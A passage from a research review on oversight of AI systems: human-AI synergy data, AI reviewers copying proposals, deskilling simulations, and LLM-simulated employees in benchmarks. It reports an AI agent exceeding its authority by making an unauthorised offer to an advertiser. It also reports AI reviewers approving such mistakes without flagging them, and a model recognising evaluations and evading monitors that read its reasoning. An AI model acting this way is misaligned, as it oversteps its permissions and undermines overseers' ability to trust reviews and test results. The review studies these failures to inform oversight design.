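The gain for creating content could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results. The evidence for the difference between the last two rows is much stronger. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

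They illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on both of these tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A weighted average with a human share of 22% would reproduce the result for hotel reviews, but no weighted average of 81% and 73% can produce the 90% for the birds. Fitting Di Santi and Florida's formula to these figures gives a synergy strength, α, of about 0.29 for the birds and −0.10 for the hotel reviews. Because α differs between tasks, a modeller who estimated it from one of these tasks and applied it to the other would get the sign wrong.

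A much larger update reached a similar result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI. Their October run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35.

The second figure is based on only the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone. The agents may also have misread papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two averages are similar, though they come from largely separate sets of studies and most of the first set used older kinds of AI. Neither average applies to every workplace, because results varied widely between experiments.

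The update found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their small average gain could have been due to chance. The new result is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. But it is consistent with the algebra. Splitting the work lets each side do what it is good at, while reviewing a complete answer allows this only if the reviewer knows when to overrule it.

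People may also need to learn when to do so. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Combined results were somewhat better in studies where participants found out how their decisions had turned out. With this feedback, AI explanations were associated with better results than the better of the person or the AI alone, and without it, with worse results. Averages from experiments without feedback may therefore underestimate how well an experienced team performs when it hears about its mistakes.

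Some experiments find a clear benefit. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o by itself. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. A simulation is questionable if it either rules out such a gain or guarantees it.

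### Reviewers who share the AI's errors

A second opinion helps only if it can differ from the first. Wang's simulations in *Recursive Organization Improvement* distinguish two reasons why AI reviewers may agree with an AI's wrong answer. They may have made the same mistake on their own, for example because they share training data, or they may have copied the answer they were shown.

One example has an AI that proposes an answer and three AI reviewers, each right 90% of the time when judging alone. On one task in ten, all four are either right together or wrong together. The majority decides, with ties broken at random. Wang raises the chance that a reviewer copies the proposal from zero to 80%:

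| | No copying | 80% copying |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers agree with the proposal | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Final decision is wrong | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| All reviewers approve a wrong proposal | 10.1% | 59.6% |

A manager watching the agreement rate would think the system was improving while the error rate nearly tripled. If reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's proposal, the error rate stays at 3.5%, even if they would otherwise copy it. An oversight policy that escalates only disagreements is particularly vulnerable to copying, because copying removes the disagreements.

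An organisation may be unable to tell from ordinary records whether a reviewer is copying the proposer or the two tend to be right and wrong on the same tasks. With one proposer and one reviewer, an 80% chance of copying and an 80% chance of a shared outcome each produce disagreement on 3.6% of tasks. Even someone who knows the right answers could not tell the two cases apart from the records. Blind review would raise disagreement to 18% in the copying case and leave it at 3.6% in the shared-outcome case.

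The cause also affects where a person is useful. Wang compared arrangements in which a person was wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as an AI, and cost four times as much. When the AIs' errors were independent, the most accurate arrangement within the budget used seven AIs and no people. When the AIs always erred together, the most accurate arrangement used a human proposer, one blind AI reviewer and a second person to settle disagreements.

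People who are individually worse than the AI still improve the result because they make different mistakes. A majority of the seven AIs is wrong on only 0.3% of tasks if they err independently, but on 10%, as often as a single AI, if they always err together. In the arrangement with two people, the proposer and the AI are both wrong on 2% of tasks. They disagree on another 26%, and the second person gets a fifth of those wrong, which adds 5.2% and brings the total error rate to 7.2%.

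The calculation depends on Wang's assumption that human errors are independent of each other and of the AI's. A real person who sees the AI's answer may adopt it, as the studies of reliance found, and some cases are hard for everyone. Both problems would make the human reviewer less useful than the model implies.

Random spot checks that overrule the AI reduce errors only if the checker is more accurate than the approvals under review. In the example with 80% copying, a proposal that all three reviewers approved is wrong 6.5% of the time. If a person who errs on 20% of tasks independently decided some of those cases again, the error rate on them would rise to 20%. A spot check that only measures how often the AI is wrong doesn't have to change any decisions, but it needs reliable answers to compare with.

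### When learning costs more than it gains

An organisation can pay to find out whether its reviewers copy one another. In Wang's simulation, a team chooses among 58 review arrangements over 48 rounds of 4,096 tasks each. One way the team can learn is to take 32 extra tasks per round, record the reviewers' judgments before and after they see the proposal, and pay for the correct answers.

In an environment with a lot of copying, the team used this evidence to choose arrangements with an error rate of 1.8%. A fixed arrangement of one AI and three blind AI reviewers, chosen without any learning, had a higher error rate of 3.5% but was worth more per task (0.871 against 0.861).

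An error costs three times the value of a task, so the better decisions saved about 0.053 per task, but the evidence cost 0.057 per task. The more accurate arrangements were also slightly more expensive to run. Learning lost money in five of the six environments. In the sixth, where people were more accurate relative to the AI, it raised the value per task from 0.607 to 0.773, because the fixed arrangement used no people.

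The simulated team keeps buying evidence until the last round, even after it has found a good arrangement. If it could stop halfway without losing accuracy, evidence would cost half as much, and the benefit of learning would exceed its cost in the example. With 500 tasks per round instead of 4,096, the same evidence would cost 0.47 per task, nearly half of what a task is worth. A small office would therefore do better to adopt blind review by default than to pay for an elaborate study of its reviewers.

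Misreading the evidence does far more harm than not having it. Wang tested a version of the program that bought the same records but assumed that nobody copied. Its error rate was 9.8%, and its value per task was only 0.623.

Evidence also goes out of date. In a separate simulation, Wang switched one of three workflows from worst to best halfway through. A team that weighed all its past evidence equally mostly missed the change and earned 0.483 per task in the last eight rounds, while a team that used only recent evidence earned 0.722. An organisation that replaces its AI model may face the same problem, because its old records describe a different system.

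### Skill loss in an eight-cycle run

*HAAS* represents deskilling with a threshold. If the AI does more than 80% of the work for three cycles in a row, the person loses 0.003 of skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the third cycle and in each consecutive cycle after it that stays above 80%. An eight-cycle run allows at most six deductions, or 0.018 in total.

Pelechano and colleagues switched this rule off in the same test they used for fatigue and trust:

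| | Software, with deskilling | Software, without | Manufacturing, with deskilling | Manufacturing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Fatigue | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Regret | 11.01 | 11.01 | 11.32 | 11.32 |
| Cost per cycle | €790.5 | €790.4 | €603.5 | €603.5 |

The only visible difference is ten cents. The team rightly concludes that deskilling is a longer-term effect that the short benchmark does not capture, but a longer run might not show much either.

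The rule may hardly have applied in these runs, because in the main comparison at L2 the AI did about 71% of the work in software and 64% in manufacturing, both below the threshold. Even the full loss of 0.018 would reduce the learner's reward by only 0.0018, because skill loss has a weight of 0.25 within well-being and so makes up a tenth of the whole reward. The description of the quality score also does not mention the person's current skill, so a less skilled person may produce equally good work in the simulation.

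The unchanged quality is therefore not evidence that staff can hand most of their work to an AI without harm. The AI-only strategy looks especially good because it gives the person no practice, yet the cost ranking leaves out what happens when the AI fails and someone has to take over.

The threshold is also a strong assumption. Someone whose AI does 79% of the work never loses any skill, while someone whose AI does 81% loses it steadily. In Di Santi and Florida's model, by contrast, even occasional AI use erodes skill, and unaided work restores it. If their program subtracts 0.002 from skill each time the AI is used, the worker with a skill of 0.50 could hold it steady by doing about one task in 14 alone. A worker with a skill of 0.90 would need to do about one in three alone, because the formula makes learning slower at high skill levels. The two rules imply very different amounts of practice,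 and neither team provides enough evidence for an organisation to choose between them.

Neither model establishes whether supervising the AI gives people practice. *HAAS* counts a supervisor's contribution as a share of the work, while Di Santi and Florida treat all AI-assisted work as a poor way to learn. Someone who works out their own answer before reading the AI's probably keeps more skill than someone who skims and approves, but a count of work modes would record both as "supervised".

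The timing of a measurement can also hide skill loss. Di Santi and Florida report the drift in workers' unaided performance at the end of each run. In P2 with mixed use, drift was practically zero at every rate of skill loss they tried, although average skill ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, probably because any loss had already happened by then. A firm that first tested its staff long after introducing an AI could likewise find no decline, because it would have no earlier score to compare with.

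### How fast people lose skill in practice

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the study covered only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots.

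The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about 21% of the starting rate. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be from about 6% to 37% of the starting rate.

Even the lower figure would be a concern in cancer screening, but the cause is disputed. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and changes in patients, the season or general trends could explain part of the difference, according to the review. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, according to the HMP Global Learning Network,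 a medical news service.

The study also cannot distinguish lost ability from changed behaviour. Doctors used to a machine that marks suspicious spots may search less thoroughly without it, even if they would recognise an adenoma as well as before. A reminder or a slower examination might correct the habit, while lost knowledge would need retraining. A simulation with a single skill score represents both as the same decline.

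A modeller's guess can be far from such data. In a rough comparison, a worker with a skill of 0.80 who lost 21% of it would lose 0.17 in three months. If a cycle lasts a week, the *HAAS* rule would take away 0.033 over the same period, about one fifth as much and slightly less than the low end of the Polish estimate. This doesn't show that the *HAAS* rate is wrong, because the Polish data are detection rates in colonoscopy, not skill scores in software development. But it does justify running the benchmark with a loss at least five times as large and a quality score that falls as skill does.

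In the complaints office, the same relative fall would mean that the employee who checks all 100 drafts catches 56% of the mistakes instead of 71%. The number of mistakes sent to customers would rise from 2.9 to 4.4 a week, even with no change in fatigue or in the AI.

Beginners may be affected differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later scored better on quality measures, when working independently, than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could have made much of the difference. Still, an AI that points out growths a beginner would have missed could teach the beginner to spot them. A model that sets a very low rate of learning with AI, as Di Santi and Florida's does, rules out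 this possibility in advance.

The model may therefore need to represent experience separately. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, designed a prospective trial around this question, with doctors at different levels of experience. A simulation could give novices a higher rate of learning with AI and experts a higher rate of skill loss. The best oversight policy might then let trainees see the AI's suggestions while having senior staff do some cases unaided. A model with one average worker could not be used to find such a policy, because it does not distinguish trainees from senior staff.

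## Simulated employees played by language models

A language model can play a nervous trainee or an impatient senior colleague from just a description of the person in ordinary English. Given that description and the latest events, it generates what the employee does next. Without a language model, the modeller normally has to choose different equations or parameters for each employee. Using language models makes it easy to simulate a varied group of employees, but much harder to find out why one of them approved a bad draft.

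### From equations to a prompt

A simulated employee usually has a role and biography, a memory, a calendar of events and a way to exchange messages with other simulated staff. In the complaints office, the prompt might describe Marta, who is 44, has answered complaints for nine years and distrusts software. When a draft arrives, the program sends the model this description, a record of her actions so far and the draft, and prompts it for her decision. The program then saves the decision, delivers any messages she wrote and moves on to the next event.

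*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole organisations with employees played by language models. Given a short description of what an organisation does, the program creates staff whose profiles draw on public catalogues of occupations. Each employee has a private workspace, a list of unfinished work and permissions that limit which files they can see. Requests, messages and meetings on a shared calendar prompt them to act. The list of unfinished work is separate from the conversation with the model, so an employee doesn't forget a promise when the program starts a new session. In one simulated firm, the staff started with 27 files and produced 470 more documents in 181 simulated days.

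*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) controls its simulated staff more tightly. An AI agent spends a working day in a small organisation where language models play its colleagues. There are 482 such colleagues across 100 workdays. Each colleague's prompt lists possible "moves" and gives the situation that calls for each one, what to say and sometimes a position to hold under pressure. Colleagues act only when something from the AI reaches them or the script calls on them. They typically take about 12 minutes to notice a message, but dealing with it takes no simulated time.

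A manager in this world could therefore approve a hundred requests in a morning without falling behind on their own work. *HAAS* at least makes workers more tired with every hour they work. A simulated employee like Marta is tired only if the text describes her as tired. The modeller can write that she has already checked 99 drafts and is exhausted, but how many mistakes she then misses depends on the language model.

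### Replicas of real employees

*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (May 2026), by Sumer Vaid and Ashley Whillans of Harvard Business School, proposes simulating a company's actual staff. Personnel records would supply each employee's role, team and manager. Questionnaires would measure their engagement, creativity, trust in the team and confidence that they can speak up. Data from office software such as Microsoft Teams would be used to reproduce each employee's working day, so if an employee had a morning of back-to-back meetings, the simulated version would too. If the company couldn't or wouldn't use such data, a language model would invent the day's events.

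The prompt first describes the employee's role and background, which leads the model to portray a typical person of that kind. It then adds the employee's questionnaire scores to bring the portrayal closer to the real person. Simulating employees this way would require their consent.

To simulate the introduction of a new AI tool, the company changes what the replicas experience by specifying who gets the tool and when. It could try three rollout plans on the same simulated staff and compare how engagement, trust and use of the tool develop from day to day. The proposal is about introducing tools, but a company could test an oversight policy in the same way, for example by requiring the replicas to approve every draft in one run and only drafts that involve refunds in another.

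Vaid and Whillans require several tests before anyone relies on the results. The replicas' psychological states should match those of real employees in their average level, how much they vary within each person, how they correlate with one another and how gradually they change. The replicas should also behave like the people they represent, and the forecasts should be accurate on data withheld from the model. In the most demanding test, the simulation must reproduce the known effect of a past change.

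Suppose that last year the complaints office began asking reviewers for a written reason with each approval, and the share of drafts they rejected rose from 6% to 9%. The modeller would build the replicas from data collected before the change, introduce the new rule and see whether the rejection rate rises by about three percentage points. A simulation that rejects 6% of drafts under both the old and new rules would match the earlier data exactly but be useless for choosing between them. The case also cannot have been in the language model's training data, so a company's own unpublished records are more useful here than a famous experiment.

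The article mentions its authors' experience of "developing and empirically validating such a platform" but gives no results. The closest published evidence is *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026), which uses invented employees. Vaid and Whillans created 300 of them, with traits that follow published norms, and had one language model write a story of six workdays for each. Other models then read the stories and rated each person's engagement, psychological safety, creativity and trust in the team at the end of each day. Of the 36 models tried, 34 completed the task.

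On average, the models correctly reproduced the direction of 84.3% of the known relations, such as the tendency of conscientious people to be more engaged. Most models also split the variation in scores realistically between differences among people and changes within one person. But they failed to reproduce the correlations within a person over time or the shape of the real distributions. The best model's day-to-day swings were within about 4% of the human figure, while the worst model's were off by a factor of about 1.5. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

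The manager cannot choose an oversight policy using a replica that reproduces only the direction of an effect. With Turan's fatigue curve, tired reviewers miss more mistakes however steeply attention declines, but a change in the steepness could reverse the recommendation.

The four states also don't include fatigue, and the models rated feelings rather than deciding whether to approve an AI's work. Six days is too short to measure well how much one day's state carries over into the next, so Vaid and Whillans rely only on the direction of their estimate. Gradual loss of skill and growing trust in an AI both depend on that carry-over.

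### What the simulated companies tested

Several research groups have built simulated companies. Most of the five discussed here test the AI that works in the company, and none compares rules for human review.

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) put AI in the manager's role in a simulator called MA-Gym. Managers based on OpenAI's GPT-5 directed AI workers and simulated human workers through 20 projects, such as a marketing campaign and a university accreditation. One manager thought through each step before acting, another assigned every task at the start, and a third had to take randomly chosen kinds of action. Each project ran with five random seeds.

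| GPT-5 manager | Goals achieved (0 to 1) | Constraints respected (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random kinds of action | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The step-by-step manager respected more of the constraints but achieved fewer of the goals. Its projects took 46.9 simulated hours on average, partly because other tasks had to wait for the simulated people. These results are weak evidence about the effects of close supervision, because the supervisor was an AI and each run ended after 100 management actions, which may have hurt the manager that intervened most. Masters and colleagues also never varied when a person had to approve something. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

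In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulated company could stay coherent for a year. Their system, TaskWeave, breaks annual goals into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, assigns the tasks to 15 simulated staff and feeds the results into the next plan. They simulated the same software company with six language models and compared the distribution of work with one that experts had drawn up.

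With stronger models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, most roles received work, but with weaker ones, especially GLM-4-Flash, work was concentrated in a few roles even though the company's structure allowed it to spread. The share of weekly goals met on time ranged from 58% with GLM-4-Flash to 87% with Gemini. One of the six models could not produce plans structured enough to score.

All six models are old, and newer ones may distribute work better. Still, the result is a reason for caution when using such a simulated company to find out which employees an oversight policy would overload. If a simulated compliance officer is overworked, the cause may be the policy or the way the language model distributes work. Running the same policy with several models would help to distinguish the two.

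OfficeTown already has most of what a test of oversight would need. Its simulated professionals delegate work to AI assistants, inspect the results, and then accept them, ask for changes or request more information. This is Supervised mode, with a language model playing the supervisor. Wei and colleagues used these exchanges to produce training data and a benchmark of 406 tasks from 23 simulated organisations. They did not measure how many bad documents the simulated supervisors accepted, or what would happen if the supervisors checked only some of the documents.

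On the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra met all the requirements in 74.4% of tasks. The next best models, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 58.4% and 50.7%. Astra missed at least one critical requirement in about a fifth of the tasks. An organisation simulating oversight could use these figures as a rough starting point for the AI's error rate, but not for the behaviour of the people who check its work.

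*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant can find and carry out an employee's pending tasks in a simulated workplace without being prompted. Scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 across the 17 models tested in the assistant. The weakest models mostly overlooked tasks, while the strongest found them but made mistakes carrying them out. The evaluation authorised all the assistant's actions in advance, so human approval did not affect the scores.

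| Simulated company | What differed between runs | What the scores describe | Compares rules for human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-Gym, by Masters and colleagues | How the AI manager assigned work | The AI manager | No |
| TaskWeave, by Zhu and colleagues | The model playing the staff | The simulator | No |
| OfficeTown, by Wei and colleagues | The AI doing the task | The AI | No |
| AutoBuddy, by Chen and colleagues | The model inside the assistant | The AI | No |
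| CoworkerBench, by Barres and colleagues | The AI in the employee's seat | The AI | No, but a side study compared people with and without an AI assistant |

### Mistakes that look like good work

CoworkerBench is the most useful of the five for deciding what to escalate, because it separates technical mistakes from organisational ones. In one workday, the AI is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The AI has to rearrange the schedule and inform everyone affected, but it must not offer an advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed. GPT-6.2 Astra made the offer without permission in two of three runs.

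Across all the models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks but only 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. They passed 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. Astra, the best agent, completed 84% of the workdays without a mistake in at least one of three attempts, but only 50% in all three. When given more time to reason, models failed to do something required 30% less often, but failed to hold back only 10% less often.

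An oversight policy that lets the AI work alone on technically easy tasks could therefore miss important mistakes. Writing to an advertiser is easy, and the email may be well written and polite, but the promise it contains makes it risky. A rule that escalates every new commitment to a customer would catch this mistake.

Barres and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers notice such mistakes. Five models read records of 446 workdays and judged whether the agent had handled each one well, without seeing the list of checks. Four of them each objected to only 22–38% of the failed workdays. They reviewed the two bad days at the television station 30 times and approved the agent's work every time. In 19 of those reviews, they described the unauthorised offer without flagging it as a problem. A model judging with the list of checks agreed with human reviewers more often than two human reviewers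 agreed with each other.

This matters for simulated employees as well as for real AI reviewers. If a language model plays the supervisor in a test of an oversight policy and shares the agent's view of what is acceptable, it will approve the agent's mistakes, and the simulation will count them as good work. Three of the five models also caught their own failures less often than other models' failures, by 24–33 percentage points. The modeller should therefore use different models for the worker and the supervisor, and should judge the outcome against criteria that people have written.

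### Real people at the simulated desk

In a side study, Barres and colleagues put real professionals in the agent's seat. The main part involved 21 people, who worked through the same eight workdays, four alone and four with an assistant based on GPT-6 Astra. The simulated colleagues and the checks were the same as for the AI agents, so the results allow a rough comparison of collaboration modes:

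| Who did the work | Checks passed | Workdays without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| Person with GPT-6 Astra | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 70.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone | 79.1% | 54.0% |

People with the assistant passed fewer checks than GPT-6 Astra did alone, but they completed nearly three times as many workdays without a mistake. They therefore look better than the AI alone only if an organisation counts flawless days rather than individual errors. GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, beat them on both measures.

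These gaps would not carry over directly to an ordinary office. The researchers had chosen workdays on which models mostly failed through poor judgement, which probably made the AI look worse. The people were also at a disadvantage, because they were new to the company, the clock ran eight times faster than normal, and the assistant could not open spreadsheets or documents. With so few participants, the true share of flawless days with the assistant could be anywhere from about 16% to 36%.

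Participants in the whole study, which also included 33 people who always had the assistant, overestimated their own scores by 27 percentage points on average, and their estimates were unrelated to their actual scores. Some thought the assistant had already sent a message that it had only drafted. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they are coping with the AI's output may get equally unreliable answers.

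### Keeping to the script and being realistic

A simulated colleague can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave nothing like a real one. CoworkerBench has 2,801 rules for its simulated colleagues' behaviour, which the models playing them never see. For example, one colleague must not agree before 10:30 to leave a figure unchanged. After a run, a separate model checks whether the colleagues followed these rules. In 2.9% of the graded runs, a colleague broke a rule in a way that could have affected the agent's result. The program discards any run in which a scripted event did not happen as written.

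Barres and colleagues reviewed how 21 benchmarks control their simulated people. They found no benchmark other than their own that checks in every run whether the scripted events happened as written and discards the runs where they did not. They cite five studies that measure how often simulated people depart from their instructions, and three that put real people in the simulated role. They note that their own checks on each run do not measure realism. Participants in the side study rated the workdays' realism at 3.8 out of 5, but commonly complained that the colleagues were terser and more formal than real ones and that the hierarchy was stricter.

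The simulated colleagues in CoworkerBench disagree with the agent because the researchers instructed them to, and at least one does so in 79 of the 100 workdays. Without such instructions, language models tend to be agreeable. Vaid and Whillans cite research showing that the training that makes models helpful also narrows the range of their opinions and behaviour, and makes simulated people more rational than real ones.

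They also cite evidence that simulated characters drift towards an average personality as a conversation grows longer. This drift differs from fatigue because it would gradually make a sceptical reviewer and a careless one more alike, whereas in a real office the careless one might get worse. A simulated employee who recovered after the program cleared the conversation might look rested, although only the length of the text had changed.

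Shortcuts are hard to reproduce for a similar reason. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only a bare description of an agent's action decided quickly and approved more than half of the unsafe requests. A language model receives the whole request every time and does not tire. It may still approve the request, as the television station's AI reviewers did, but a clearer prompt or a shorter queue might not help it as it would help a person. A simulation could therefore match the real approval rate and still be wrong about how to improve it.

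### Simulated customers compared with real people

The best direct comparisons between people and their simulated versions involve customers rather than employees. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. They then had 31 language models play the same customers, with the same AI agent serving both groups. The models were more cooperative than the people and varied less in their behaviour. They gave all the details at once and were less likely to complain.

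| | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

A company that tested its agent on the easiest simulated customers would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations but get 36. If every failure went to an employee, the staff would handle nearly two thirds more cases than planned. In a simulation with Turan's fatigue curve, the extra cases would also make the employees less accurate.

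Such a bias is not simple to correct. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's prompt to make it behave more like the people, some features improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They tried this on only 50 tasks, so better prompts may exist. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries and found that the simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would therefore not work.

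Changing the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. In CoworkerBench, by contrast, Barres et al. found no significant difference when three models played the simulated colleagues. They compared only 30 tasks, which may be too few to detect a modest effect. The simulated colleagues also follow much more detailed instructions than the customer, which leave the model less to decide. More detailed instructions are likely to make the result more stable, but they also make it depend more on what the researchers assumed about the colleagues.

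The usual quality tests can miss some faults in simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated users gave one chosen agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of four sets of tests for simulated users detected the bias. A simulated supervisor with a similar preference could make one AI product appear to need less oversight than another.

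### Simulated teams compared with real ones

Almutairi and colleagues compared simulated teams with real three-person teams from an earlier study, who had searched for 35 victims in a virtual rescue mission and rated their teamwork in a questionnaire. They ran 20 simulations based on the participants' average characteristics and gave the simulated members an adapted version of the questionnaire. The simulated members rated their teams lower than the real participants did on all six measures, with the largest gaps in coordination and leadership. The trust ratings were closest to the human ones, but the researchers had set the level of trust themselves, high in ten runs and low in the other ten, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model can simulate how trust develops realistically.

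A separate test suggests that the simulated members didn't need each other much. When Almutairi and colleagues stopped them from communicating, the members still rescued everyone, in 718 steps instead of 731. Without memory they needed 1,062. The task was simple, and the 13-step difference may mean little. But an organisation studying how colleagues warn each other about an AI's mistakes would need a simulation in which communication affects the outcome.

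Larooij and Törnberg named the general problem in the title of their 2026 review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. Simulated employees still lack a direct comparison in which real reviewers and their simulated versions check the same AI drafts for several weeks, with the mistakes and their locations known in advance.

### When the AI recognises the test

Unlike an equation, a language model playing an employee may detect that it is in a test and behave differently. Vaid and Whillans warn that a simulated employee that infers this may give more socially desirable answers about its own state. In a test of an oversight policy, it might report feeling alert and engaged after 300 approvals, which would make the policy look harmless.

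The AI under oversight can also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that the model recognises evaluations. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Astra leads CoworkerBench, where Barres and colleagues try to hide the test by telling the agent that its colleagues are human and forbidding the colleagues to mention tests or grading. If Astra recognised the test anyway, its score may overstate its ability, although it still failed to complete half of the workdays reliably.

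If the AI behaves better in the simulation than at work, the effect on an oversight policy can be large, because the least supervised work depends most on the AI's good behaviour. In the complaints office, checking only 40 of the 100 drafts cost €872 a week, compared with €1,080 for checking all of them. Suppose that at work the AI makes two more serious mistakes a week than it did in the simulation, both in the 60 replies that nobody reads. Under the selective policy both mistakes reach customers, and the weekly cost rises to €1,272. A reviewer who checks everything catches 71% of such mistakes, so the cost of full checking rises only to €1,196. An office relying on the simulation would have chosen the wrong policy, even if the simulated reviewer was perfectly realistic.

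## How the choice of score and settings changes the winner

Even a perfectly realistic simulation cannot rank oversight policies until someone chooses a score. The weekly cost in the complaints office counts a serious mistake as €200 and an hour of review as €50, but it leaves out reviewer exhaustion. Another office could reasonably add a cost for exhaustion, and might then prefer a different policy for the same simulated week. The simulation's settings, including some that modellers rarely vary, can also change the ranking.

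### Cheapest or responsible

*HAAS* ranks its governance levels by cost, but Pelechano and colleagues also apply three pass-or-fail screens to the runs. Each later screen adds conditions to those of the one before.

| Screen | Conditions it adds |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Quality, fatigue, loss of skill and the person's share of the work stay within limits, and nothing breaks an oversight rule |
| Reasonable | Human work is not too monotonous, the person and the AI share enough tasks, and the AI does little high-value work alone |
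| Responsible | The person keeps a minimum share of high-value work, and risky tasks still involve both the person and the AI |

The team published pass rates for manufacturing, with 30 seeds and three versions of the learner's reward:

| Strategy | Learner's reward | Cost per batch | Fatigue | Acceptable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only | – | €65 | 0.358 | 0% | 0% |
| No rules | Quality, time, cost, well-being | €147 | 0.926 | 13% | 0% |
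| Moderate rules | Quality, time, cost, well-being | €151 | 0.889 | 53% | 53% |
| No rules | Cost, time | €134 | 0.850 | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate rules | Cost, time | €153 | 0.899 | 33% | 33% |
| No rules | Quality, cost, time | €148 | 0.930 | 3% | 0% |
| Moderate rules | Quality, cost, time | €151 | 0.891 | 50% | 50% |

AI-only costs less than half as much as any other strategy in the table, but it cannot pass any of the three screens, because each requires some human participation.

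The gap between 53% and 0% on the responsible screen also results largely from how the rules and the screen are defined. The moderate rules stop the AI from working alone on tasks above a certain risk score, and the responsible screen checks whether risky tasks involve both the person and the AI. The learner without rules has no such restriction, and its standard reward includes only a small penalty for excluding the person from valuable work. When its reward covered only cost and time, all 30 runs passed the acceptable screen and none passed the responsible one. With the moderate rules, every run that passed the acceptable screen also passed the responsible one, whatever the reward.

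Even with the rules, 14 of the 30 governed runs failed under the standard reward, probably because of fatigue. Across the six rows with a learner, the higher the average fatigue, the lower the acceptable pass rate, which suggests a fatigue limit of about 0.89. Pelechano and colleagues do not publish the limits. In *HAAS*, a rested worker reaches a fatigue of 0.89 after more than 12 hours of uninterrupted work, so some managers would consider that limit far too lax. A slightly laxer limit would remove most of the governed policy's advantage on the acceptable screen. Three quarters of the runs without rules had a fatigue of 0.941 or less under the standard reward, so most of them would pass with a limit of 0.95, if fatigue was the reason they failed.

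The reward can also have unexpected effects. Without rules, the learner rewarded only for cost and time left the worker less tired than the learner whose reward gave well-being a 40% weight, presumably because the cost-and-time learner handed more work to the AI.

The team tuned the reward weights and the well-being thresholds before the main runs. It prioritised settings that satisfied its constraints over settings that improved the objective, but does not list the constraints. If they included the screens, the pass rates partly reflect the tuning.

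Having no rules was cheapest in software, but Pelechano and colleagues recommend moderate governance as the pragmatic choice. They point to its balanced shape on a chart with four axes: quality, low fatigue, low regret and the rate of responsible runs. The chart has no separate axis for cost. An organisation that agrees with that choice of axes and adopts moderate governance would pay about €23 more per feature in the standard software scenario than with no rules.

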